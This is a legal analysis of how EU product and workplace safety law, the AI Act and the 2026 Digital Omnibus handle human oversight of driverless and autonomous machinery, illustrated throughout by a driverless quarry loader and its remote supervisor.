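# Human oversight requirements for self-operating machines in EU product and operational safety law

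## Rules for building a machine and rules for using it

Human oversight, in European Union law, is a person's ability to monitor a running machine, understand what it is doing and intervene. Several EU laws require it, some covering how manufacturers build machines and others how people use them. These requirements are hardest to apply to self-operating machines, which work without continuous human control.

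A driverless wheel loader in a gravel quarry scoops rock from a pile, carries it to a crusher and tips it in, all day. Several laws require human involvement with such a machine, but the person required differs from law to law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires the manufacturer, where relevant, to build in a remote link to a "supervisor", the person responsible for supervising driverless machinery. The regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive in January 2027.

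The quarry's owner has other duties under the European Union's *Council Directive 92/104/EEC* (1992), which covers safety in mines and quarries. According to a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, the employer must keep the workplace under the supervision of a person in charge and give especially risky work only to competent staff. The supervision duty applies when workers are present, so an employer who cleared the pit of people might escape it, unless someone in an on-site control room still counts as present. A third law, on work equipment, allows only trained workers to drive self-propelled machines.

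The rules refer to a supervisor who oversees a machine, a person in charge who runs a site, and a driver. No rule requires them to be the same person, and this loader has no driver. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds a general duty of human oversight. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law the EU adopted in July 2026, that duty covers machinery only through further Commission measures, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

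### Product rules: from risk assessment to CE marking

A product rule is a legal requirement that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service. The EU's scheme for such rules dates from 1985 and is still called the "New Approach". Legislators set safety goals and leave the engineering to industry. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, contrasts this with the older method, in which legislators wrote technical specifications into the law itself.

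The loader's manufacturer begins with a risk assessment. Its engineers set out the intended use and any foreseeable misuse, list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each injury would be, and decide which risks they must reduce. If they intend the machine's behaviour to evolve after sale, they must also assess the hazards this could foreseeably create. They use the results to identify which essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation apply. These requirements are binding goals, such as the rule that a fault in the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation.

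The annex also sets an order for dealing with hazards. The manufacturer must first design the hazard away or minimise it, then add protective measures against what remains, and only then rely on users to take care, by warning them about the remaining risk and specifying any training they need.

Goals this general are hard to build from, so harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, supply the detail. The Commission requests them from the European standards organisations. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities must presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Following a standard is voluntary, and a manufacturer can choose another solution if its technical file demonstrates compliance. In practice, the system relies heavily on the standards. Mahler puts the number linked to the old Machinery Directive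 at over a thousand.

Next comes conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the product meets its legal requirements. Who carries it out depends on the machine:

- For most machinery, the manufacturer checks its own design and production.
- For one list of riskier products, which includes chainsaws, presses and devices that detect people, the manufacturer may check itself only if it has followed harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications covering all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must bring in a notified body, an independent assessor that a Member State has authorised.
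- For a second, shorter list, a notified body must always take part. This list includes systems that perform a safety function and whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

Driverless operation in itself is on neither list. A manufacturer could sell a driverless loader with conventionally programmed safety functions without outside assessment. If the loader learned from experience where people tend to walk and used that to decide when to brake, a notified body would have to assess the learning system, but not the rest of the machine. The Regulation's recitals exempt software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. A neural network that engineers train and then freeze before sale does not clearly belong with either the learning systems or the exempt software.

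If the loader passes the assessment, the manufacturer draws up an EU declaration of conformity and thereby assumes responsibility for the machine's compliance. The manufacturer then fixes the CE marking to the loader to show that it complies, and keeps the technical file for at least ten years. Member States may not then obstruct the loader's sale on grounds that the Regulation covers.

The European Parliament and the Council make these rules, and the Commission can amend parts of them by delegated act. Member States enforce them through market surveillance authorities, which check products and can act against unsafe ones. Each Member State sets its own penalties. A manufacturer who has reason to think a machine does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it.

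### Operational rules: employers, authorisations and traffic

An operational rule governs who uses a machine, where and how. The Machinery Regulation leaves most of this to the Member States. They may set requirements to protect people who install or use machinery, as long as those requirements do not allow changes to the machine that are incompatible with the Regulation. A government could require the quarry company to keep a trained person on duty, but could not use the same power to have the loader rebuilt in a way that conflicts with the product rules.

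The European Union's *Directive 2009/104/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) sets minimum rules for the use of work equipment. It requires employers to provide equipment that complies with the applicable product laws, and this duty is the main link between the rules for building machines and the rules for using them. Its annex on use covers who may drive mobile equipment, how the equipment moves around a work area, and how employers keep workers on foot out of its way. Each Member State turns the directive into national law and may add stricter requirements. Labour inspectors enforce that law.

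The duty to keep pedestrians clear of a driverless loader makes sense, but it is unclear how to apply the rule that only trained workers may drive it. Either the rule does not apply, because nobody drives the loader, or it applies to someone in a control room who does not use a steering wheel.

Outside the workplace, operational rules more often require the user to get permission. A drone operator may need an authorisation from the national aviation authority before a riskier flight. A motorist needs a licence and must obey a traffic code, which the police enforce.

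A company that uses a machine can also become subject to the rules for building one. If the quarry company bought an ordinary loader and fitted a driverless kit that the manufacturer had not foreseen, it would probably have made a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation. This is a change not planned by the manufacturer that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires, for example, new protective devices and changes to the existing safety controls. The company would then take on the manufacturer's obligations for that loader, including a new conformity assessment.

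Which laws apply depends on the type of machine. The Machinery Regulation excludes most aircraft, ships and road vehicles, but covers a crane mounted on a lorry. For civil drones, *Towards regulating human oversight* (Nawaz, 2025) identifies separate EU regulations on design, operation and traffic. The AI Act amended other product laws, including those for road vehicles and marine equipment. Its full title lists them and is reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke. National law and, at sea, international conventions largely govern the use of cars and ships.

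| Machine | Main product rules | Main operational rules |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and site machinery | Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC; from January 2027, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | National law implementing Directive 2009/104/EC; in quarries and mines, also Directive 92/104/EEC |
| Civil drones | Delegated Regulation 2019/945 | Implementing Regulations 2019/947 (operation) and 2021/664 (traffic) |
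| Road vehicles | Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144 | National traffic and licensing law |
| Ships | Directive 2014/90/EU (marine equipment) | Law of the flag state, under international conventions |

### Automated, autonomous, and where the human stands

An automated machine follows steps or routes fixed in advance. An automated loader, for example, drives eighty metres, tips, reverses and starts again. An autonomous machine chooses its own actions in response to its surroundings. An autonomous loader might pick a new place to dig as the pile changes shape, or steer around a parked truck. "Self-operating" covers both, as it does for Nawaz. Many machines mix the two. Mahler separates a robot's navigation from its handling of objects, and a loader could follow a fixed route while deciding for itself how to fill the bucket.

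Statutes do not always follow this usage. The Machinery Regulation defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as mobile machinery that ensures its own essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. The definition does not depend on how the machine picks its route, so a loader on a fixed path can be legally autonomous. EU drone law treats a drone as either fully autonomous or not autonomous at all. Nawaz (2024) criticises this approach in *Regulating Autonomy in Civilian Drones* for ignoring the levels in between.

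How much a machine decides is separate from what the people around it do. Writers usually describe a human as in, on or out of "the loop", but they use these terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them causally. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs to completion by default but the person can stop or change it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

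If the loader stops at the crusher and waits for someone to click before it tips, that person is in the loop. If it tips after ten seconds unless someone presses "stop", that person is on the loop, even if the two screens look nearly identical. If the loader works through the night and nobody can affect what it does, people are out of the loop.

Oversight also varies in timing. A person watching the loader live can stop the current bucketful, while someone who reads the logs each morning can only change what happens next. A third person might set the distance at which the loader brakes for an obstacle, which affects every emergency stop, although no human could react fast enough to make one. Baum and Laux count the first two as on the loop, and the third as well if that person can later revise the setting based on how the machine behaves; otherwise, choosing the setting is ordinary design.

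On this account, oversight is always an on-the-loop role, but an overseer must also be ready and able to monitor consciously and intervene to reduce risk substantially. A worker who clicks "approve" for every load without looking is not overseeing the machine, even if the process cannot continue without that click.

The same person can be both in the loop and on the loop, for different decisions. The Machinery Regulation bars driverless machinery from operating while its supervisory function, the remote link to the supervisor, is inactive. If a person has to log on to activate the link, they are in the loop for the decision to start work and on the loop for each load afterwards.

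### Preventing harm and fixing responsibility

Legislators have two reasons to want a human overseer: the overseer might prevent an accident, and somebody is answerable if one happens anyway. Similarly, product safety law aims to prevent death, injury and damage, while product liability law compensates people once these have occurred (de Graaf and Veldt, 2022, *The AI Act and its impact on product safety, contracts and liability*).

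A driver in the cab can prevent harm and be held responsible for failing to do so. Without a driver, these two roles can be separated. A supervisor named on the duty roster may be answerable for an accident even if the alert arrived only as the loader hit someone, too late to prevent it. A sensor can stop the loader in time but can't be held responsible if it fails. The manufacturer is responsible for the machine's compliance without having watched it operate.

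Drone law has a similar problem. In an abstract for a University of Oslo talk, Nawaz notes that the rules provide for flights without any human intervention, yet require the operator to assign responsibilities for them, which may make the provision redundant. In a University of Oslo interview, Nawaz discusses U-space, the EU's largely automated traffic management for drones, where it is unresolved who is responsible when something goes wrong and there were no human controllers.

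The two purposes of oversight, reducing risk and assigning responsibility, can support each other, since a supervisor who expects to answer for an accident has a reason to pay attention. But this works only where attention can change the outcome. Baum and Laux define the overseer by risk reduction, without committing to a particular theory of moral responsibility. Risk reduction seems the better test of whether a supervisor is worth having, because a legislator who only wants someone to hold responsible can require a signed declaration instead.

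### A machine that needs nobody and may not run alone

Under the Machinery Regulation, the loader counts as autonomous because it ensures its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". Yet it must be unable to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. The manufacturer therefore has to build a machine that is safe unattended but can operate only while a link that exists solely for human supervision is active.

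The Regulation describes the supervisor's surveillance as "non permanent", so the link must be live but nobody has to watch the screen at every moment. Annex III also requires manufacturers to take account of the ergonomic principle of avoiding monitoring that demands lengthy concentration. Mahler observes that the product rules do not specify the conditions under which a human must supervise or how to staff the role, and leave this to standards, user instructions and other laws. The operational rules that could fill this gap are mostly older, and refer to a trained driver and a person in charge of a site with workers in it. So if a quarry company buys a loader that will not run without a supervisory link, neither set of rules specifies how many loaders one supervisor may watch or how quickly that person must respond.

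## The AI Act's oversight duty and how it reaches machines

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight. Article 14 binds the "provider", the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. Article 26 binds the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system in its work. In the quarry, the provider would be the loader's manufacturer and the deployer would be the quarry company.

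Neither article will apply directly to machinery, and the Commission's replacement rules have to reflect Article 14 but not Article 26.

### What Article 14 requires of the design

Article 14 first requires providers to design and build high-risk AI systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This design duty does not itself require anyone to carry out the oversight.

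Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. Under the article, it is aimed especially at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. Oversight is therefore partly a backstop, like user care under the Machinery Regulation, which requires designers to remove hazards before they rely on users to take precautions.

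How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The article has no scale of autonomy, and it is not obvious how more autonomy should change the oversight in practice. A loader that picks its own route gives a supervisor more to check than one on a fixed route, but it is harder to predict, so watching it may achieve less.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a manufacturer might fit a remote stop button and write in the instructions that someone must check the cameras before each shift.

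The article then lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong. The loader's supervisor might need to know that its cameras work badly in dust.
- Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- Interpret the output correctly, for example by telling a warning about an obstacle from a warning about a dirty sensor.
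- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or use a stop button or similar procedure to bring it to a halt in a safe state.

This list suits software that advises people better than it suits heavy machines. For example, a bank clerk can reverse a decision to refuse a loan, but not a collision. For the loader, the ability to stop it matters most, and even that takes some engineering, because a loader that halts on a steep ramp with its bucket raised may not be in a safe state.

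Article 14 requires a specific number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For machines, the article does not set a number of overseers, a limit on how many systems one person may watch, or a response time.

### What Article 26 requires of the user

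The German engineering association VDE, in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), describes Article 14 as setting design and information duties for providers and operational duties for deployers. But the operational duties get their legal force from Article 26, which requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

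A supervisor's authority to stop a machine is easy to overlook. A supervisor may have a working stop button and know exactly when to press it, but still hesitate if company policy requires the shift manager's consent to halt production. That policy falls under Article 26 rather than Article 14, which covers the stop button itself.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk and keep its logs for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives. Deployers otherwise remain free to organise their own staff.

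The two articles depend on each other. Article 14 describes the abilities of people "to whom human oversight is assigned", but only Article 26 requires anyone to assign that oversight.

### When a machine's AI counts as high-risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product's conformity. Annex III separately lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and would rarely apply to a loader.

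A component can count as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of both. A vision system that detects people near a factory robot and stops the robot meets the first test. An AI system that decides where to spray a field may be meant only to save chemicals, but it meets the second because it endangers people if it fails to account for someone nearby. Software that only forecasts crop yields is not a safety component.

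By this reasoning, the loader's navigation software would be a safety component even if the manufacturer sold it purely to move more rock, because a navigation error could make the loader hit someone. The July 2026 amendments added a similar distinction to the Act, excluding AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or performance unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The condition about third-party assessment is harder to apply. The Machinery Regulation has two lists of riskier products, and only one makes a notified body compulsory in every case. The European Commission counts products on both lists as meeting the condition, because it regards self-assessment as a procedural option that doesn't change the product's risk. A company that makes AI-based people detectors therefore can't avoid the high-risk class by following a standard and using self-assessment.

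Driverless operation alone does not put a loader on either list, so its AI is high-risk only if it falls under the entry for embedded safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Industry representatives cited by IBF Solutions, a machinery-compliance firm, say the meaning of this phrase is not yet settled.

The loader might detect pedestrians with a neural network that the manufacturer froze before sale. If the entry covers only systems that keep learning, the loader's AI would not be high-risk, and no version of Article 14 would apply to it. The same network would probably be high-risk if another company sold it separately as a people detector, because such detectors are on one of the lists. The oversight duty would then depend on whether the network was sold separately or as part of the loader.

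### Section A, Section B and the 2026 move

Even when a product's AI is high-risk, Article 14 applies directly only if Section A of Annex I lists the relevant product law. Section A includes the laws on lifts, toys and medical devices. Section B includes the laws on aircraft, cars, trains and marine equipment, and Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in these products from almost all of the AI Act.

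Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to Section B products, and the provisions that still do are mostly administrative. Article 6(1) classifies the products' AI as high-risk. Article 60a lets Member States allow tests in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112 mainly amend other laws and deal with transition and review. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision, apply only once the sector's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

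Read literally, Article 2(2) also removes Article 4, which requires companies to support AI literacy among their staff. Oddly, a quarry company would then have to support the AI literacy of people who work with the loader's fuel-saving software, which isn't high-risk, but not of people who work with the high-risk AI that keeps the loader from hitting someone.

Machinery was in Section A until 27 July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to Section B. The Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and must ensure that the "relevant requirements" of Section 2 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contains Article 14, "are reflected". They must do the same for Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (logs), 72 (monitoring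 after sale) and 73 (reporting of serious incidents).

The wording for civil aviation, which was already in Section B, is weaker. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III must be "taken into account". The Commission could presumably consider Article 14, find that it suits aircraft badly and give reasons for departing from it. For machinery, the rules must contain something recognisable as Article 14, and the Omnibus also requires a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. The Commission still has some discretion, because it decides which requirements are relevant and can adapt them to machines.

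| | Section A products, such as lifts | Machinery | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Applies directly | The Commission must ensure that it is "reflected" | The Commission must take it into account |
| Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 | Apply directly | The Commission must ensure that they are "reflected" | Not on the list |
| Date | 2 August 2028 | New rules must apply by 2 August 2028 | No deadline |
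| Article 26 | Applies directly | Not on the list | Not on the list |

One advantage of aviation law is that the Commission can regulate the machine and the person together. The EU's basic aviation regulation gives it power over drone operations and remote pilots as well as drone design, whereas the Machinery Regulation lets it regulate only the machine.

### The duty to assign a person

The Commission must carry over the duty to build a machine that someone can oversee. It does not have to carry over the duty to assign someone to that task, because the list for machinery omits Article 26.

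The lawmakers left out Article 26 but took Articles 17 and 19 from the same section (Section 3 of Chapter III). Both bind providers, as do Articles 72 and 73 for the most part. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets requirements for designing and building machines, so a duty on employers would be out of place there. A delegated act also cannot change the essential elements of a law, and extending the Machinery Regulation to the people who use machines would probably do that.

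Another part of the Omnibus lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements for Section A products where the product's own law protects people at least as well. The Commission may limit only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so Article 26 still applies. A hospital that uses a high-risk AI medical device must therefore assign a competent overseer, whatever the Commission decides about the device's design, while a quarry company that uses a high-risk AI loader has no such duty under the AI Act.

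Article 14 could restore part of the duty because it allows providers to specify measures for the deployer to carry out. If the delegated act keeps this option, the manufacturer could state in the loader's instructions that a trained person with authority to stop the machine must be on duty. The Commission might even require such an instruction to keep protection from falling below the level of the AI Act. But the Machinery Regulation does not oblige users to follow the instructions, and the rule in Article 26 that obliges deployers to do so would not apply. The quarry company would therefore have to follow the instruction only if some other law required it.

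Two workplace directives together cover much of the competence and training that Article 26 requires, and some of its duty to inform workers. The EU's framework directive on safety and health at work, 89/391/EEC, requires employers to assess risks, consider workers' capabilities when giving them tasks, consult them about new technology, and train them when new equipment or technology arrives. The work equipment directive described in the previous section adds duties to inform and train the people who use a machine.

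The workplace safety directives do not expressly require an employer to appoint anyone to oversee a self-operating machine, or to give that person authority to stop it. Their training duties assume that someone is already using the equipment. The quarry directive comes closest because it requires a person in charge, but that person supervises a workplace with workers in it, and the directive does not cover warehouses. An inspector or a court might still decide that the general duty to keep workers safe required an employer to have someone watching a driverless machine, depending on the risks at the site. Workplace law also helps less where there are no employees, as when a self-employed farmer runs a weeding robot alone.

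A Member State could close the gap by copying the relevant sentence of Article 26 into its national law on work equipment, though the duty would then differ from country to country. The Machinery Regulation lets Member States protect the people who use machines, and the AI Act, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, does not prevent them from adopting rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

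The reading is therefore largely correct. Machinery law takes on the AI Act's requirement to design for human oversight, but not its requirement to assign a trained person with the authority to carry it out. Workplace law makes up for the missing training requirement, but it does not require employers to assign an overseer or give that person authority.

### The unions' objection and the lawmakers' reply

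Trade unions opposed the move to Section B, mainly because the replacement rules do not exist yet. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) argues the European Trade Union Confederation's case with a hypothetical forklift whose AI is supposed to detect an imminent collision and brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise the person, and the driver brakes just in time. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault.

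They argue that the Machinery Regulation contains no obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act, so workers have to wait, possibly until August 2028, for rules whose content is still unknown. They fear that these rules will be a weaker version of the AI Act's. They also warn that narrowing the term "safety component" any further could take systems such as AI-supported braking out of the high-risk class.

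The lawmakers reply in the recitals to the Omnibus that the two laws could overlap if both covered the same machine, and that the machinery sector needs simpler rules. They say the change transfers the requirements and keeps the same level of protection. According to a summary published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, industry received the Omnibus well. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that studies occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. EUROGIP adds that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

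The evidence that the AI Act duplicates product law is mixed. For driverless machinery the overlap is real, because the Machinery Regulation already requires a supervisory function and Article 14 would have added a second set of oversight requirements. But another recital of the same Omnibus describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them". Ståhl and Romani are right that the Act already had ways to reduce duplication. For Section A products, it makes its own requirements part of the assessment under the product's law, so manufacturers do not need two separate procedures.

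They are less convincing on the interim gap. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for all products covered by Annex I until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. So Article 14 would not have applied to a forklift sold in 2027 even if machinery had stayed in Section A.

The move to Section B matters more if the Commission is late. Article 14 will apply to lifts on 2 August 2028 without any further decision, but nothing equivalent will apply to loaders until the Commission has adopted a delegated act and Parliament and the Council have had a chance to object. They have two months to do so, and either can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would need to send them the act by about the start of April 2028, and manufacturers would need it well before then to redesign their machines.

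Machinery law offers some protection in the meantime. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require some software-based safety systems to record data about their safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year. This data might provide the record missing from the forklift example. But the requirement is meant to let a manufacturer prove conformity when an authority asks, so it gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see the data.

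### The delegated act and the draft standard

Ståhl and Romani reported in August 2026 that the Commission had begun work on amending the Machinery Regulation, but the new requirements were still unknown. The Commission's expert group on machinery, where officials discuss the Regulation with Member States and industry, was next due to meet on 22 October.

Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, the Omnibus lets manufacturers follow those written for the AI Act. If they do, authorities must presume that the AI meets the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one. This seems right, at least for oversight. Before the delegated act applies, a manufacturer that ignores the AI Act's oversight standard breaks no AI-specific oversight rule, although it must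 still meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements.

The oversight standard is also unfinished. In February 2026, VDE expected the standard EN 18229-1 to help turn the legal duties into engineering measures. By August, human oversight had its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3, which DIN, Germany's standards body, published as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for comment until 7 October.

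The draft covers several matters that Article 14 leaves open. It sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review. It also has clauses on the time available to react, overloaded overseers and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Other clauses cover testing for automation bias, moving a system to a safe state and limiting the risk that remains when a provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer.

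The draft's clause on reviewing "oversight assignments" is close to the subject of Article 26. But if the delegated act contains no duty to assign an overseer, a quarry company that ignored the clause would not be in breach, and following the clause would not show that the company had assigned one.

Standards for AI in machinery are further behind. The European Commission (2025) told the expert group that its request for new machinery standards, adopted in January 2025, covers AI-powered safety features but builds on the standards for the AI Act. Standards bodies and consultants have been checking around 670 existing machinery standards against the new Regulation. Draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concern that the existing standards only partly cover the new requirements, particularly on AI and cybersecurity.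 If no suitable standard covers a product's digital elements, a manufacturer that could otherwise have assessed the product itself may have to pay a notified body to do it.

The oversight standard could be ready around spring 2027 if it moves as quickly as the standard on quality management. In October 2025 the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC (2025), announced that AI standards could skip the usual final vote after a positive public enquiry. The quality management standard was then about to enter its enquiry, and they adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The oversight standard would give a presumption of conformity only after the Commission published a reference to it.

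If the standards bodies take the faster route and skip the vote, they address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. Manufacturers could then be designing to the first version while objections to, for example, its clause on reaction time remain unresolved.

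## The supervisor of driverless machinery

The Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, applies to machines sold in the EU before 20 January 2027, and its rules for mobile machinery assume a driver. The driver is the operator responsible for the machine's movement, and may ride on it, walk beside it or guide it by remote control. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021) listed this assumption among the Directive's gaps, because the Directive did not provide for driverless machines or set requirements for autonomous ones.

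The Directive allowed manufacturers to sell such machines if they met its general requirements, such as assessing the risks and protecting people from moving parts. But it had no rule on what should replace the driver's view of the surroundings, or on whether anyone had to be able to stop a driverless machine from a distance.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, fills this gap with a new role, the supervisor. It applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027. A quarry company can therefore keep running a driverless loader it bought in 2025 without linking it to a supervisor, unless someone later modifies the loader substantially.

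### Drivers, operators and supervisors

The Regulation keeps the old definition of a driver. Point 3.1.1 of Annex III adds definitions of the supervisor and the "supervisory function", which is "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders. It also defines "autonomous mobile machinery", which must have an autonomous mode that ensures all the machine's essential safety functions within its travel and working area.

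Because the definition depends on the operating mode, a loader that has a supervisor in autonomous mode can need a driver later the same day. If a mechanic drives it to the workshop from the cab, for example, the mechanic is a driver, and the loader must be unable to travel unless the driver is at the controls.

To be autonomous in the legal sense, a machine must also ensure all its essential safety functions itself. A loader fails this test if its sensors can't reliably detect people and the manufacturer relies on someone in a control room to spot them on camera and brake. That person looks more like a driver using a remote control, even if the manufacturer calls them a supervisor. Stricter rules apply to remote-controlled machines, which must stop automatically if, for example, the driver loses control or no validation signal arrives within a set time.

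The Regulation defines the supervisor as the person responsible for supervising autonomous machinery. This definition is almost circular and sets no requirements for training, location or working hours. "Person" seems to mean a human being here, because the Regulation uses "natural or legal person" where it includes companies, as in its definition of a manufacturer, and because a supervisor has to be able to see the machine's working area.

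It is less clear whether a supervisor is also an "operator", a term that covers anyone who operates or moves a machine. This matters because the Regulation's ergonomic rules protect operators, including from monitoring that demands lengthy concentration. A supervisor who starts the loader or sends it to a safe spot fits the definition. If supervisors did not count as operators, the rule on monitoring would not cover the people whose job is to monitor.

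Another ergonomic rule requires some learning machines to communicate their planned actions, and the reasons for them, to operators in a comprehensible way. Mahler sees a paradox, since "operator" traditionally implies direct control and these machines make decisions autonomously. The paradox mostly disappears if the operator can be a supervisor, who needs to know what the machine will do because nobody is steering it.

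### What the supervisor sees and may order

Point 3.2.4 of Annex III requires that, while the supervisory function is active, the information from the machine give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of its operation, movement and safe positioning. This is demanding for a loader, because a forward camera and a dot on a map would not show whether the rear wheels were close to an edge, and a dirty lens might make even a full set of cameras inaccurate.

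The information must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. Engineers can program an alarm for a danger they foresee, but for an unforeseen one they can only have the machine report signs of trouble, such as two sensors that disagree, an unusual tilt or a trip to the crusher that takes too long. If the loader wrongly classifies a person as a shadow, it probably won't alert the supervisor to them.

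The loader already ensures its own essential safety functions, so the supervisor probably only has to deal with events the loader wasn't designed to handle, such as a rockfall across the route or an engine fire, and to recover the loader after it has stopped somewhere awkward.

The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor can't steer the loader around a boulder to keep production going, raise its speed or tell it to ignore a sensor. The control system must also keep performing its safety functions when the supervisor gives an order, so if the supervisor presses "start" while somebody is standing in front of the bucket, the loader must stay where it is.

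Limiting the supervisor's control protects people near the loader from the supervisor's mistakes as well as the machine's. It also gives the supervisor less power than Article 14 of the AI Act, which refers to overriding a system's output. If dust triggers the pedestrian detector and the loader will not move, the supervisor cannot override it from the control room, and someone may have to clean the sensor in person. The Commission will have to reconcile the two approaches in the delegated acts due by August 2028.

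Under point 3.2.4, the function must allow "those actions" only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. This restriction is sensible for starting and moving the loader, but "those actions" also include stopping it. Read literally, the point would require the manufacturer to disable the remote stop button when the pedestrian detector or the cameras fail.

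Other parts of Annex III suggest that this can't be the intention. One requires that nothing impede the stopping of moving parts. Another requires that the failure of any component of a protective device either stop the moving parts or prevent them from starting, so a loader with a broken detector should already be stopping by itself. The difficult case is a loader whose sensors still work but whose supervisor can no longer see it. Letting the supervisor stop it is clearly safer. The general rules on stop controls and emergency stops do not settle whether the supervisor may do so, because the Regulation does not apply them to a mobile machine's travelling function.

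A driverless machine must not be able to operate while its supervisory function is inactive, so a loader that drives behind a rock wall and loses its radio connection has to stop working. The Regulation separately requires that a communication failure must not create a hazardous situation, so the loader needs a controlled way to stop, and it must not start unexpectedly when the signal returns.

The Regulation does not specify how long a connection may drop before the function counts as inactive. A half-second limit might make the loader unusable in a deep pit with poor coverage, while a limit of several minutes would let it work unsupervised for that long.

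### A live link or a person at the other end

Since the surveillance is non-permanent, nobody has to watch the screen constantly. It is less clear whether anybody has to be there at all, because the Regulation does not define "active".

On a technical reading, the supervisory function is active when the device is on and connected. This suits a law about design, since a manufacturer can build a lock into the loader but can't make somebody sit in the quarry's control room. On the other reading, the function is active only if someone is available to respond. This fits the Regulation's definition of the function as surveillance, which a device cannot do for the supervisor. It also fits the requirement for alerts about situations that need the supervisor's intervention, since those alerts would be pointless if nobody were there to receive them.

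The second reading fits the purpose better, but the manufacturer can only partly implement it. It could design the loader to require a login before each shift and to stop if the supervisor does not answer an occasional prompt, but point 3.2.4 mentions neither measure. If a company leaves a logged-in screen in an empty office, its loader may still comply with the product rules, and any breach would have to come from how the company uses it. Even a supervisor at the desk may not have time to act, depending on the machine's speed and how much warning they get.

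If one supervisor monitors ten loaders on a screen, two requirements would help the supervisor avoid stopping the wrong one. A remote control unit must clearly identify the machine it controls, and the supervisor must be able to see a loader's working area before giving it an order. Neither requirement would help the supervisor handle two alerts at once.

### What "where relevant" leaves open

Autonomous machines need a supervisory function only "where relevant". The phrase must mean more than "where the machine is autonomous", because the sentence it appears in already covers only autonomous machines. It most likely refers to the manufacturer's risk assessment. Under the general principles of Annex III, most requirements apply only if the machine presents the corresponding hazard. A light robot that carries parcels slowly along a closed aisle might not need a supervisor, while a twenty-tonne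 loader probably would.

The ban on operating while the function is inactive must have the same limit, or a machine that did not need the function could never run.

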